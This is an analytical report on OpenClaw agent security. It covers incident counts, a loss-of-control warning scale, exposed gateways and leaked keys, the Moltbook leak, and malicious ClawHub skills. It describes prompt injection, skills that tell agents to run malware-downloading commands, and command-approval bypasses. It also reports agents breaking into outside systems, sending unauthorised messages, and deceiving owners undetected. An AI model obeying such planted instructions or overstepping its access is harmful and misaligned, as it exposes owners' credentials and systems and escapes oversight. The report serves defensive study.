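The same uncertainty affects the later figures. OpenClaw was still gaining stars quickly in the spring. If use was also growing while reports fell, agents may have become better behaved, or people may have grown bored of posting about them. The rise in July coincided with a burst of publicity. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic made further disclosures within two weeks. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* dates the run of stories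 about rogue AI to that month. Anyone who had read these stories had a reason to look more closely at their own agent's behavior and to post about it.

A company that keeps records of its own agents can do much better, because it can calculate how often incidents occur. IST reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to those tests, which had a misconfigured internet connection, but Anthropic could repeat the search with the next model and compare the rates.

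### What OpenClaw users report

For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin collected more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026 from 13 Reddit forums on OpenClaw and related subjects. They asked two language models to flag posts about security and kept the 1,218 that both flagged. Two people then checked each post independently, with a third settling disagreements, and 162 remained. The team also reviewed 358 issues labelled as security on OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180.

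The researchers then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. One report can describe several flaws. One Reddit post, for example, mentioned an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and missing logs. In the 342 reports, the researchers found 521 weaknesses of 59 types, which they sorted into eight categories.

| Category | Weaknesses | Share | Typical problem |
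|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | A gateway without proper authentication, or an agent with excessive permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private chats or keys that appear in outputs or dashboards |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that changes what the agent does |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A malicious skill that runs with the agent's privileges |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Credentials in unprotected files |
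| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent that repeats a failed step all night and runs up a bill |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did |

These are shares of what people wrote about, and some wrote about things that had not happened to them. The post that gave the paper its title, for example, warns of what a malicious email could do. The researchers state that a label means a report contains evidence of a type of weakness, and that they did not check whether anyone could exploit it. A category can therefore be large because the problem is common, easy to notice, or something people had been reading about.

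The total is also uncertain. The team read 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. That result is consistent with up to about 1.5% of all the rejected posts being relevant. If the models rejected 20,000 posts, they could have missed as many as 300 relevant ones, nearly twice the number in the final sample. Akhond and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds.

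Their interpretation is close to the distinction between tooling faults and lasting ones. They regard secrets, network, resources and monitoring failures (18% of the total) as ordinary security hygiene problems with established remedies. They consider access, injection and execution failures (64%) more structural, because an agent uses its permissions by choosing tools, and outside text can influence that choice. They treat exposure mostly as a consequence of the other failures.

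The access category, which accounts for 64% of OpenClaw's problems, includes some that developers can correct, such as open gateways and permissive defaults. It also includes agents that sent unauthorised messages, which is a much harder problem. The catalogue classifies flaws by mechanism, so a missing password and an overreaching agent can fall under the same heading.

The team also extracted 543 pieces of security advice from the comments. The most common was to give the agent as little access as possible (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%) and monitoring what it does (14%). Akhond and colleagues take the repetition as a sign that users are making up for protections the software should have had.

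### Who reports, and what they leave out

A constant bias makes a count too high or too low but does not affect its growth rate. If a tenth of all screenshots were fake in both October and March, the 4.9-fold increase would stand. The trend becomes misleading when the bias changes, and several of the biases here probably did.

Some of the evidence may well be fake. A public link to a chat is hard to forge, but most agents run outside chat websites, so their owners post screenshots, which anyone can edit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that they told Claude to mark down promotional posts, jokes and implausible claims. They also compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot verify every card, but a cluster of them is a reason to investigate. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows the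 method's limit. Yellow Cards can suggest that a drug causes a rash, but regulators can't work out how often it does so without knowing how many patients took the drug.

The people who post are not typical users either. According to Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work reported most of the Observatory's cases this year. The original researchers expected this and suggested adding Reddit and GitHub as sources. York's sample comes from those sites, but the people who join OpenClaw forums may be more careful or more worried than most owners.

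Both counts are probably too low. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, but say nobody can tell by how much without the AI companies' internal records. Many companies don't let employees publish transcripts, and less technical users may not realize that anything unusual has happened. The Centre's study has a more serious problem, because it looks for covert behavior but relies on users having noticed it. It misses any agent that successfully deceives its owner, so the count could fall if agents became better at concealment. Verma (2026) makes a related point about AI companies in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

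Shaffer Shane and colleagues turned to X partly because older incident databases rely mainly on news stories. Journalists prefer cases that are new or emotive, or that injured somebody, so they are unlikely to cover a deleted folder. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from the beginning of May to the end of July. The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

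Data from the incidents monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also show that the trend depends on the denominator. Media coverage of AI incidents has grown, but it has fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor can also count a report about incidents as a new incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is about the Observatory's July figures, but the monitor's software classified it as an AI incident.

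### Warning levels

IST's scale is an attempt to judge how serious the situation is without relying on a total. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the approach from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance which signs would point to an attack and then watch for them. The paper lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without authorization, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behavior. A documented case of any of these is called an indication.

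| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or behavior that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
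| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures no longer work, and there is harm on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

In February the authors declined to say which level the world had reached. IST rated the summer's laboratory incidents Level 2, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the scale. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and IST itself identified three in one of those incidents: deception, manipulation and taking resources without authorization. The hobbyist record is just as hard to place on the scale. It contains hundreds of reports from real use, some with measurable harm,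 but nearly all of them are minor and many owners could undo the damage.

The scale combines how common a behavior is with how serious it is, though one can rise without the other. "Sporadic" and "widespread" also describe rates, which incident reports cannot establish because they lack a denominator. The indicators are still a helpful checklist for describing a single case.

### Four tests

Since the counts cannot show how often agents fail, they cannot support a forecast of how often agents will fail. But showing that a failure *can* happen under particular conditions takes only one well-documented case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe some of their incidents as "proofs of existence", and this is probably the best use of the whole record. Four questions about each kind of failure can then help to separate tooling faults from lasting ones:

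1. Does it return after developers have fixed it?
2. Does it appear in other agent frameworks?
3. Does it appear among operators with money and security staff?
4. Does it rise or fall with stronger models?

Because OpenClaw's code is public, anyone can check when a repair was made. If people running the repaired version still have the problem, the repair missed the cause. The version matters more than the date of the report, because many owners update late or not at all. A closed issue on GitHub is weak evidence of a repair, since projects also close reports that they consider invalid. A fault can also last even when every patch works, because the failure comes back by another route. For instance, developers may block one way of sending stolen data out, and attackers then find another.

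A failure that also occurs in a separately written framework is unlikely to come from a mistake in OpenClaw's code. The comparison works only if the other framework is separate, and Meta's Muse, for example, could have inherited a fault from OpenClaw. Two frameworks may also run the same model and share its weaknesses.

Hobbyists make beginners' mistakes, and a company with a security team should make fewer. If the same failure happens there, inexperience alone doesn't explain it. A lack of reports from companies is much weaker evidence that they avoid such failures, because they have good reasons to keep quiet. What an incident shows also depends on which protections were on at the time, since laboratories sometimes disable them to see what a model can do.

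The question about stronger models is the hardest to answer because it does require rates. The best evidence comes from side-by-side experiments on older and newer models. How often agents make mistakes and how much damage they do also need separate answers, because an owner whose new agent makes half as many mistakes but handles ten times as much money can expect to lose five times as much.

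## Exposed machines and leaked credentials

On 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. According to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does security research for the US government, the researcher could read the agents' configuration files, which held credentials for the apps their owners had connected. The researcher also ran an agent's skills by typing requests into the panel's chat window, and gained root access (full administrative control) inside the agent's container.

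The agents worked as designed, but for a visitor whom ordinary access control should have stopped. Nobody had to trick a model. If any part of the hobbyist record supports the view that OpenClaw's problems are just those of new software, this part does.

### How a gateway becomes reachable

If a program listens for network connections only on the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect to it. If it listens on all the machine's addresses, anyone who can reach the machine can try to connect. A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet, but a rented server often has a public address and no such protection. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789 (a port is a number that identifies which program a connection is for), so a scanner can look for gateways by trying that port at every address on the internet.

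Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's gateway was originally open to other machines by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, states that in January the gateway listened only locally unless the owner changed it, and that the documentation told people to connect from elsewhere through an encrypted tunnel. *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026), an overview by the security blog CyberDesserts, blames older versions that listened on all addresses "out of the box". Both accounts may have some basis, since the container images still listen more widely than a regular installation. The difference matters because developers can correct a bad default for every new user at once, but they can't stop an owner from opening a port on purpose.

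Owners may open an agent's gateway to the network so they can use the control panel from another device. The start-up command in a guide from the cloud company E2B opens the gateway this way and protects it with a token, a long random string that works as a password. The guide also recommends restoring secure device authentication after the first tests, but an owner who stops reading once the agent works will miss that step. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* rates mistakes of this sort as often at least as great a risk as flaws in the code.

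### Why agents collect keys

An agent that sorts email, updates a calendar, posts to Slack and pays for its own model calls needs a credential for each of these. It also works overnight, when nobody is awake to type a password, so the framework has to store the credentials where it can use them unattended.

*OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, from Auth0, which sells login software, describes a single plain-text file of API keys (credentials that one program uses to identify itself to another) that every skill could read. Some other credentials, such as WhatsApp logins, were in separate files in the same folder. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned that loose file permissions could let an intruder on the machine extract the credentials. CyberDesserts describes one group of malicious skills that copied the keys for cloud services and AI models from OpenClaw's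 configuration file.

Keys also leak through logs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a case in which the software wrote the token for the owner's Telegram bot into its debugging log. Anyone who pasted that log into a public request for help would have published the token.

Credentials can also leak by a less familiar route, the model's context. If an owner pastes a key into the chat, or the agent opens a file that contains one, OpenClaw sends the key to the model's provider with the rest of the context and saves it in the transcript. OpenClaw masked keys in its status output, but not in raw transcripts. The agent can also repeat any key in its context. The security company Intruder says it confirmed several cases in which attackers got API keys and email out of agents just by talking to them.

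### Counting exposed machines

Censys saw the number of visible instances grow from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Bitsight, a security-rating company, found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* then reported over 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. Jeremy Turner, a vice-president at SecurityScorecard, said exposure normally falls after the first scan as people apply patches. This time it rose because new users were arriving faster than existing ones were securing their machines.

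By 12 February the press was reporting 135,000 exposed OpenClaw agents. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) called this a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. Two later counts conflicted, though both came from Censys's data. In late March an executive at the network-security company Cato Networks looked up the count during an interview and got almost half a million, according to Claw Times. On 31 March, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reported 63,070.

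| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages titled with either of two earlier names, Moltbot and Clawdbot |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Instances seen during a period of 13 days |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | Instances found in the first day of scanning |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | A later count from SecurityScorecard's research |
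| Late March | Claw Times | Almost 500,000 | A live search of Censys's data, with no query given |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that Censys recognised on four ports in a fresh scan |

The counts differ partly because they use different units. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early total as 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, so one address can have several instances. A count built up over days will also be higher than a snapshot because it includes machines that have since gone offline and may count a server twice if its address changed.

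The way a scan identifies the software affects the count even more. Censys's January search used the program's former names, so it would have missed any panel already named OpenClaw. The March search identified the software from its responses, but only on four ports. In late March, CyberDesserts used another scanner, Shodan, to search only for machines that announce the program by name, and found 61.

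The security company Penligent separates three meanings of "exposed": gateways that respond to the network, control panels with weak or missing access controls, and versions with known flaws. Most of the panels Censys saw in January required a token to view anything. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an early alert from the University of Hong Kong, counted more than 900 with no authentication, a much smaller but much more vulnerable group. SecurityScorecard judged that known flaws would let an attacker run programs remotely on 35.4% of the deployments it observed. Patches for the best-known of those flaws had been available since late January.

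CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in the six weeks to 31 March. This seems too confident, because the calculation subtracts a Censys figure from a SecurityScorecard figure, and the two companies scan separately. Censys's data alone would suggest that exposure nearly tripled between January and March, but its January and March searches also differed. These figures don't show whether the number of open gateways rose or fell. They also don't show whether version 2.0 made a difference, because none of the counts reaches past March.

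There is less evidence that criminals used the open gateways than that they looked for them. On 31 March, 9,993 internet addresses were probing port 18789, which other programs also use, and the monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, logged 52 requests for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April. SecurityScorecard matched the machines or addresses of 549 of its first 40,214 instances to earlier breach activity, which may have begun before anyone installed OpenClaw on them.

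### The Moltbook database

The largest known leak of agent credentials came from Moltbook, the social network for agents. Matt Schlicht built the site by "vibe coding", which means having an AI write the code from descriptions of what it should do. The site stored its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that the security company Wiz found a Supabase key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. This key is meant to be public and only identifies the project. Rules in the database, called row-level security, are supposed to control which records each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had none. Anyone who copied the key could read and alter the entire live database without logging in.

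Wiz's researchers could see 1.5 million authentication tokens and a few thousand private messages between agents. They could also see about 35,000 email addresses according to CyberDesserts, or 30,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each token gave control of one agent's account, so an attacker could have posted as any agent on the site, including the well-known ones. The missing rules also let strangers edit existing posts. That was arguably worse than the leak, because an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would then read.

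The database listed only 17,000 human owners for its 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script.

Schlicht fixed the fault after several rounds of correspondence with Wiz. It was purely a tooling fault, since the protection already existed and the site had not used it. On an ordinary forum, the same omission would have leaked members' messages. It was more serious on Moltbook because the accounts belonged to programs that act on what they read, and many of those programs had access to somebody's email. Wiz's Gal Nagli pointed out that AI has made it much easier to build a site than to build one securely, so inexperienced developers may produce more leaks like this one, even if each is easy to repair.

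### What the security advisories describe

Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The project says it had published 535 by the end of April, so the 470 are probably most of the reports it accepted.

| Part of the system | Advisories | Share | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | A client gains access or permissions it should not have |
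| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% | A stranger passes as an approved contact |
| Command approval | 77 | 16.4% | A forbidden command passes in an unusual spelling |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% | A tool accepts an unsafe value, such as an attacker's address |
| Sandbox container | 39 | 8.3% | Weak settings let a process out |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% | OpenClaw trusts third-party content without checking it |
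| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | Outside text reaches the model looking like an instruction |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% | Faults at the operating system, the model provider or another agent |

Many of these mistakes were basic, including how OpenClaw identified senders in chat channels. On the messaging service Nextcloud Talk, every user has a permanent identifier and a display name they can change at will. OpenClaw accepted either when checking whether a sender was allowed. If an owner allowed messages from "alice", any other user could change their display name to alice and give the agent orders. Telegram usernames had a similar problem, because a contact can give up a username and somebody else can claim it. By February, thirteen advisories had recorded this error across different services. The developers had thought of matching by name as a feature, so the project's automated tests checked that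 it worked.

The developers fixed the problem mostly by deleting code. For Telegram, they also wrote a tool that looks up the permanent ID number behind each username in an owner's settings, so that legitimate contacts would keep their access.

Command approval failed because OpenClaw compared the text of a command with a list of permitted ones, but an operating system accepts many spellings of the same command. Attackers could get past the check by abbreviating an option or splitting a line in two. Most of the 77 advisories in this group stem from the mistaken assumption that a command can be reliably identified by its text.

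Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of this to the framework's design, in which each part applies its own rules about whom to trust. The 15 chat adapters had no shared routine for identifying a sender, so different developers made the same mistake separately.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, where prompt injection takes place. This is weak evidence for Steinberger's view that OpenClaw's problems are ordinary bugs, because the project does not count injection by itself as a vulnerability, so few advisories would cover it. In the user reports that the York team collected, injection made up about a sixth of the weaknesses.

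### A flaw and its relatives

The best-known flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253, could affect owners who had never exposed a machine to the internet. The control panel runs in the owner's browser and stores the token for the gateway. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a link could tell the panel to connect to an attacker's gateway, and the panel would send the token there without checking the address. The attacker's page could then use the token on the real gateway, switch off its safety controls and run commands. Setting the gateway to listen only on the loopback address did not prevent the attack, because the owner's own browser made the connection.

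OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.1.29, a few days before the public announcement on 3 February. The fix seems to have worked, but closely related flaws kept appearing. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code that sends outgoing messages and the code that handles the agent's own tools also wrongly trusted a supplied gateway address. CyberDesserts lists a flaw, repaired in version 2026.2.25, that let a malicious web page gain access to the gateway by guessing. A third route from a web page appeared two weeks later, through a proxy that the gateway had been configured to trust, according to SOUL.md's *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026).

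Each of these was a separate bug with its own patch, but by mid-March web pages could reach the gateway in two new ways. OpenClaw's most recent audit gives some evidence on whether the same *kinds* of mistake are still recurring.

### The September audit

In 2026 OpenAI began paying for security reviews of important open-source software. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, describes the programme in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Its engineers use AI models to search for flaws and work with maintainers to fix them. The first week produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects.

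OpenClaw underwent a security audit over the summer. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account of 21 September, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The developers fixed everything they could act on, both in version 2.0 (numbered 2026.8.1) and in an older release that the project still supports. The findings therefore describe the code shortly before version 2.0.

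The audit's results look much better than the spring's. Of the 121 gateway advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted, 54 were critical or high severity. But an audit and a set of reports from outsiders are different samples, and the project has an interest in how its own recap reads. OpenAI, which runs the programme, also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. The count may still be right, but a second audit paid for by someone else would be useful.

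The kinds of fault are more informative than their number. Permissions failed to carry over when a request passed through several steps. The framework had more than one internal name for the same thing, so two parts of it could treat that thing differently. It sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. If an owner withdrew someone's access, a task already under way could continue as before.

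These flaws resemble those found in the spring, when the chat adapters also treated a name as proof of identity and the command list approved one command while the machine ran another. The individual bugs were gone by September, but their underlying causes remained.

Agents are especially prone to this. An ordinary web request finishes in a fraction of a second, so one permission check at the start is usually enough. An agent's task may run for hours and pass through several tools, a helper agent and a chat channel. If a colleague with limited access asks for something in a group chat, every later step has to preserve that limit. If one step drops it, the request can run with the owner's full permissions. Engineers know how to handle this by checking permissions again at each step, but they have to remember to do so in every new feature, and OpenClaw adds features quickly.

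### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, describes changes aimed at these faults. An approval now stays attached to the exact request, command, session and person that received it. Removing a device cancels its old access. Before using a sandbox or installing a plug-in, the software checks again that it is the same one the owner approved.

The handling of credentials has improved too. In the spring the project began to replace keys with references, so that a setting contains only the name of a secret and OpenClaw fetches the value when it needs it. In version 2.0 a protected credential can reach a supported service without appearing in any text the model sees, so the agent can't leak it by repeating it from its context. Any other key that an owner pastes into the chat is as exposed as before.

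The Register, a technology news site, criticised version 2.0 for storing secrets unencrypted and for leaving the sandbox off by default. Leaving the sandbox off seems more serious, because encryption would protect the keys only in some cases, such as a stolen disk or a leaked backup. An agent that works overnight has to be able to decrypt its own keys with nobody present, and an intruder who controls the agent's account on the machine can generally decrypt them too.

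A sandbox would limit what such an intruder, or a confused agent, could reach. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one user's October experiment with version 2026.9.3, run with the sandbox disabled. The agent refused to create one file outside its workspace, but it could read, change and delete other files outside it. Before the test, OpenClaw's built-in security check had rated the disabled sandbox as a critical problem. The software now warns about this weakness, but it still lets the owner decide whether to use a sandbox.

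### Repaired, recurring and unknown

Better engineering fixed or nearly fixed several of the failures within months, as the young-software view predicts. A regular installation now accepts only local connections, Moltbook's database has access rules, and a stranger can no longer get in by means of a display name.

Even so, open servers will probably keep turning up, because the mistake isn't limited to one program. In May 2026 Censys found 12,520 MCP servers that required no credentials (Backlist, *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers*, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools and data. The Chinese security company 360 confirmed 23 vulnerabilities across OpenClaw and ten products derived from it (*OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*), but the derived products are not independent examples. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw also has no central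 way to update every installation, so a patch protects only the owners who install it.

The concentration of credentials is the problem least likely to go away. Auth0, which sells products for delegation, argues that delegation is the answer: a service gives the agent a separate, limited permission instead of the owner's full key. This would make many leaks less harmful. But an agent that answers all of someone's email needs permission to read all of it, however that permission is stored.

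Better data could settle much of the disagreement. To measure exposure, one scanner would need to repeat the same search every month, record each instance's version and whether it requires a token, and divide the number of instances it finds by an estimate of how many installations are running. It would be most useful to compare machines set up before and after a default changed. If new installations are just as likely to be open, owners are opening them, and safer defaults will not help much. A second audit of permission faults, with the same length and method as the first, could show whether the old causes still account for most of them.

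Stolen keys are harder to count from outside. The companies that issue them could publish how many they cancel each month after suspected theft from an agent, and how much access each one gave.

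## Malicious skills in open marketplaces

A skill can do harm without containing a program. Unlike an ordinary software package, it holds instructions for an agent to follow, so a sentence telling the agent to download a tool works as a command. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, explains that the agent loads a skill's full text into its context when the skill's description seems to fit the task. Virus scanners look mainly for known malicious code, and many skills have no code to scan. Koc and colleagues found code files in 10% of ClawHub's skills in May 2026. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues found scripts in 44% of the skills they collected in March.

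A standard installation does not isolate skills from the agent's privileges, so a skill for summarising videos can also use the agent's access to files, commands and email. ClawHub tries to protect users by checking skills before installation, and its record since January gives some idea of how much checking can achieve.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on the ClawHub marketplace. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts released 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. The next day, another security company, Koi, disclosed the attack and named it ClawHavoc (Koi, 2026). Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had audited every skill on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed skills from there.

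The attackers imitated tools that people were likely to search for. Koi found 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 for YouTube and 17 for Google's office programs. Another 29 used variants of ClawHub's name, and 28 posed as automatic updaters. Some of the skills came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which Antiy CERT thinks an AI probably wrote.

The documentation included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper tool before using the skill. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which a scanner can't open, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

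Most of these attacks worked by tricking a person into running a malicious command. This technique, known as ClickFix, had been common since 2024, for example in fake error messages that offered a command as the fix. Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks* describes the agent passing such a command on to its owner. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes versions with instructions for the agent to run the command itself.

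A few skills outside the main campaign could do harm even if the owner made no mistake after installing them. Koi found a working search tool for the betting site Polymarket that had one malicious line of code among hundreds of harmless ones. When an owner asked about the markets, the agent ran the tool, which gave an attacker control of the machine.

### Counting malicious skills

Early estimates of the share of malicious skills ranged from 2% to 20%, largely because the companies counted different things. The security company Snyk produced the lowest estimate by running automatic detectors over every skill ClawHub had ever hosted and checking some of the results by hand (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). The highest comes from Bitdefender, which published a first estimate in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*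 and then raised it.

| Source | Malicious | Sample | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 (11.9%) | All 2,857 skills then listed | Skills that Yomtov confirmed |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 (about 7.7%) | A marketplace of over 10,700 skills | All the malicious skills found so far |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 (1.9%) | 3,984 skills hosted up to 3 February | Only those the team confirmed by hand |
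| Bitdefender, first estimate | About 17% | Skills it analysed in the first week of February | "Malicious behavior" |
| Bitdefender, later estimate | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) | ClawHub's packages | Results of the company's scanner |
| Antiy CERT | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository to 5 February | Packages from 12 accounts, including deleted ones |

The figure of 76 is a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their detectors flagged. Their detector for suspicious downloads, the main technique in ClawHavoc, flagged 10.9% of skills, close to Koi's 11.9%. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore be skills that Koi had confirmed and Beurer-Kellner's team had not yet reviewed.

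Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 packages is harder to reconcile, since it would be 30% of the 3,984 skills in the Snyk sample. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of them, one 677 and the other 390. Bitdefender's two reports list 354 and 199 for the same accounts, about half as many in each case. Antiy CERT may have counted several versions of the same skill, or the accounts may have kept uploading after Bitdefender's counts.

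Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also found that 7.1% of skills, about 283, handled credentials carelessly, for instance by having the agent print a key in its output. Their developers may have meant no harm. Altogether, 1,467 skills (36.8%) had some kind of problem. Snyk (2026) called these "1467 Malicious Payloads" in the headline of a blog post, and *SoK* (2026), an academic survey, gives 36.8% as ClawHub's "malicious-skill rate", about nineteen times the rate the team had confirmed.

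The choice of rate makes a large difference to an individual user. If a fraction r of skills is malicious, someone who picks n skills at random will get at least one malicious skill with probability P:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If someone installs five skills chosen at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − 0.119)⁵, or 47%, at Koi's rate. At the confirmed rate in the Snyk sample, it is 1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵, or 9%.

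However, Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026) found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads. Popular skills may be safer, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. But attackers can fake popularity. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that in March, researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count, and pushed a test skill to the top of ClawHub's ranking. According to Tencent, agents that choose their own skills also favour those with the most downloads.

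The risk also depends on the kind of skill someone wants. Bitdefender classed 54% of the malicious skills it found as cryptocurrency tools, so a trader who installed five cryptocurrency skills probably ran a much higher risk than average.

### What ClawHub's scanning caught and missed

ClawHub first responded with a report button, which Steinberger added in early February. If three different users report a skill, ClawHub hides it automatically. The marketplace then added a virus scan by VirusTotal, which checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, and ClawScan, the language-model review that gives each skill a verdict.

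This seems to have worked against the crudest attacks. Tencent scanned about 50,000 skills in April and found that openly malicious ones had largely disappeared, but better-disguised ones remained. Koc and colleagues report that ClawScan rated 206 (0.3%) of the 67,453 skills in a 31 May snapshot as malicious and another 37.8% as suspicious, meaning someone should review them before trusting them. The 0.3% is not directly comparable with Koi's 11.9%, because it is based on automatic verdicts and excludes both deleted skills and malicious ones that ClawScan missed.

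Between February and May, Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked and found five. Two, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite almost unchanged, with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

Another of the five skills had a malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. The software company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

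These five cases don't establish how common malicious skills are, but they show that an attacker could reuse a well-publicised trick three months later and that a public warning did not always lead to removal. Both are tooling faults that ClawHub could address by rejecting oversized files, comparing new skills with known lures and acting faster on outside reports.

In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Acronis had counted more than 575 malicious skills. This total shows that the attacks were numerous, but not whether malicious skills now make up a larger or smaller share of the marketplace.

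### How far scanners disagree

On 1 June ClawHub announced a partnership with the chip company Nvidia, whose scanner SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared SkillSpector with VirusTotal and with a scanner that searches for risky patterns in code and text. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three. A single scanner accounted for 82% of the flagged skills.

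The scanners look for different things, and SkillSpector sometimes flags the function people want a skill for. One skill uses the owner's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because its behavior matches its description. Warnings about data leaving the machine were slightly more common among clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996).

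Koc and colleagues also report that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills judged malicious and SkillSpector only 7%, which they take as evidence that the two tools cover separate kinds of threat. That conclusion seems too strong, because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged the other 14. Its low score may mostly reflect missing scans.

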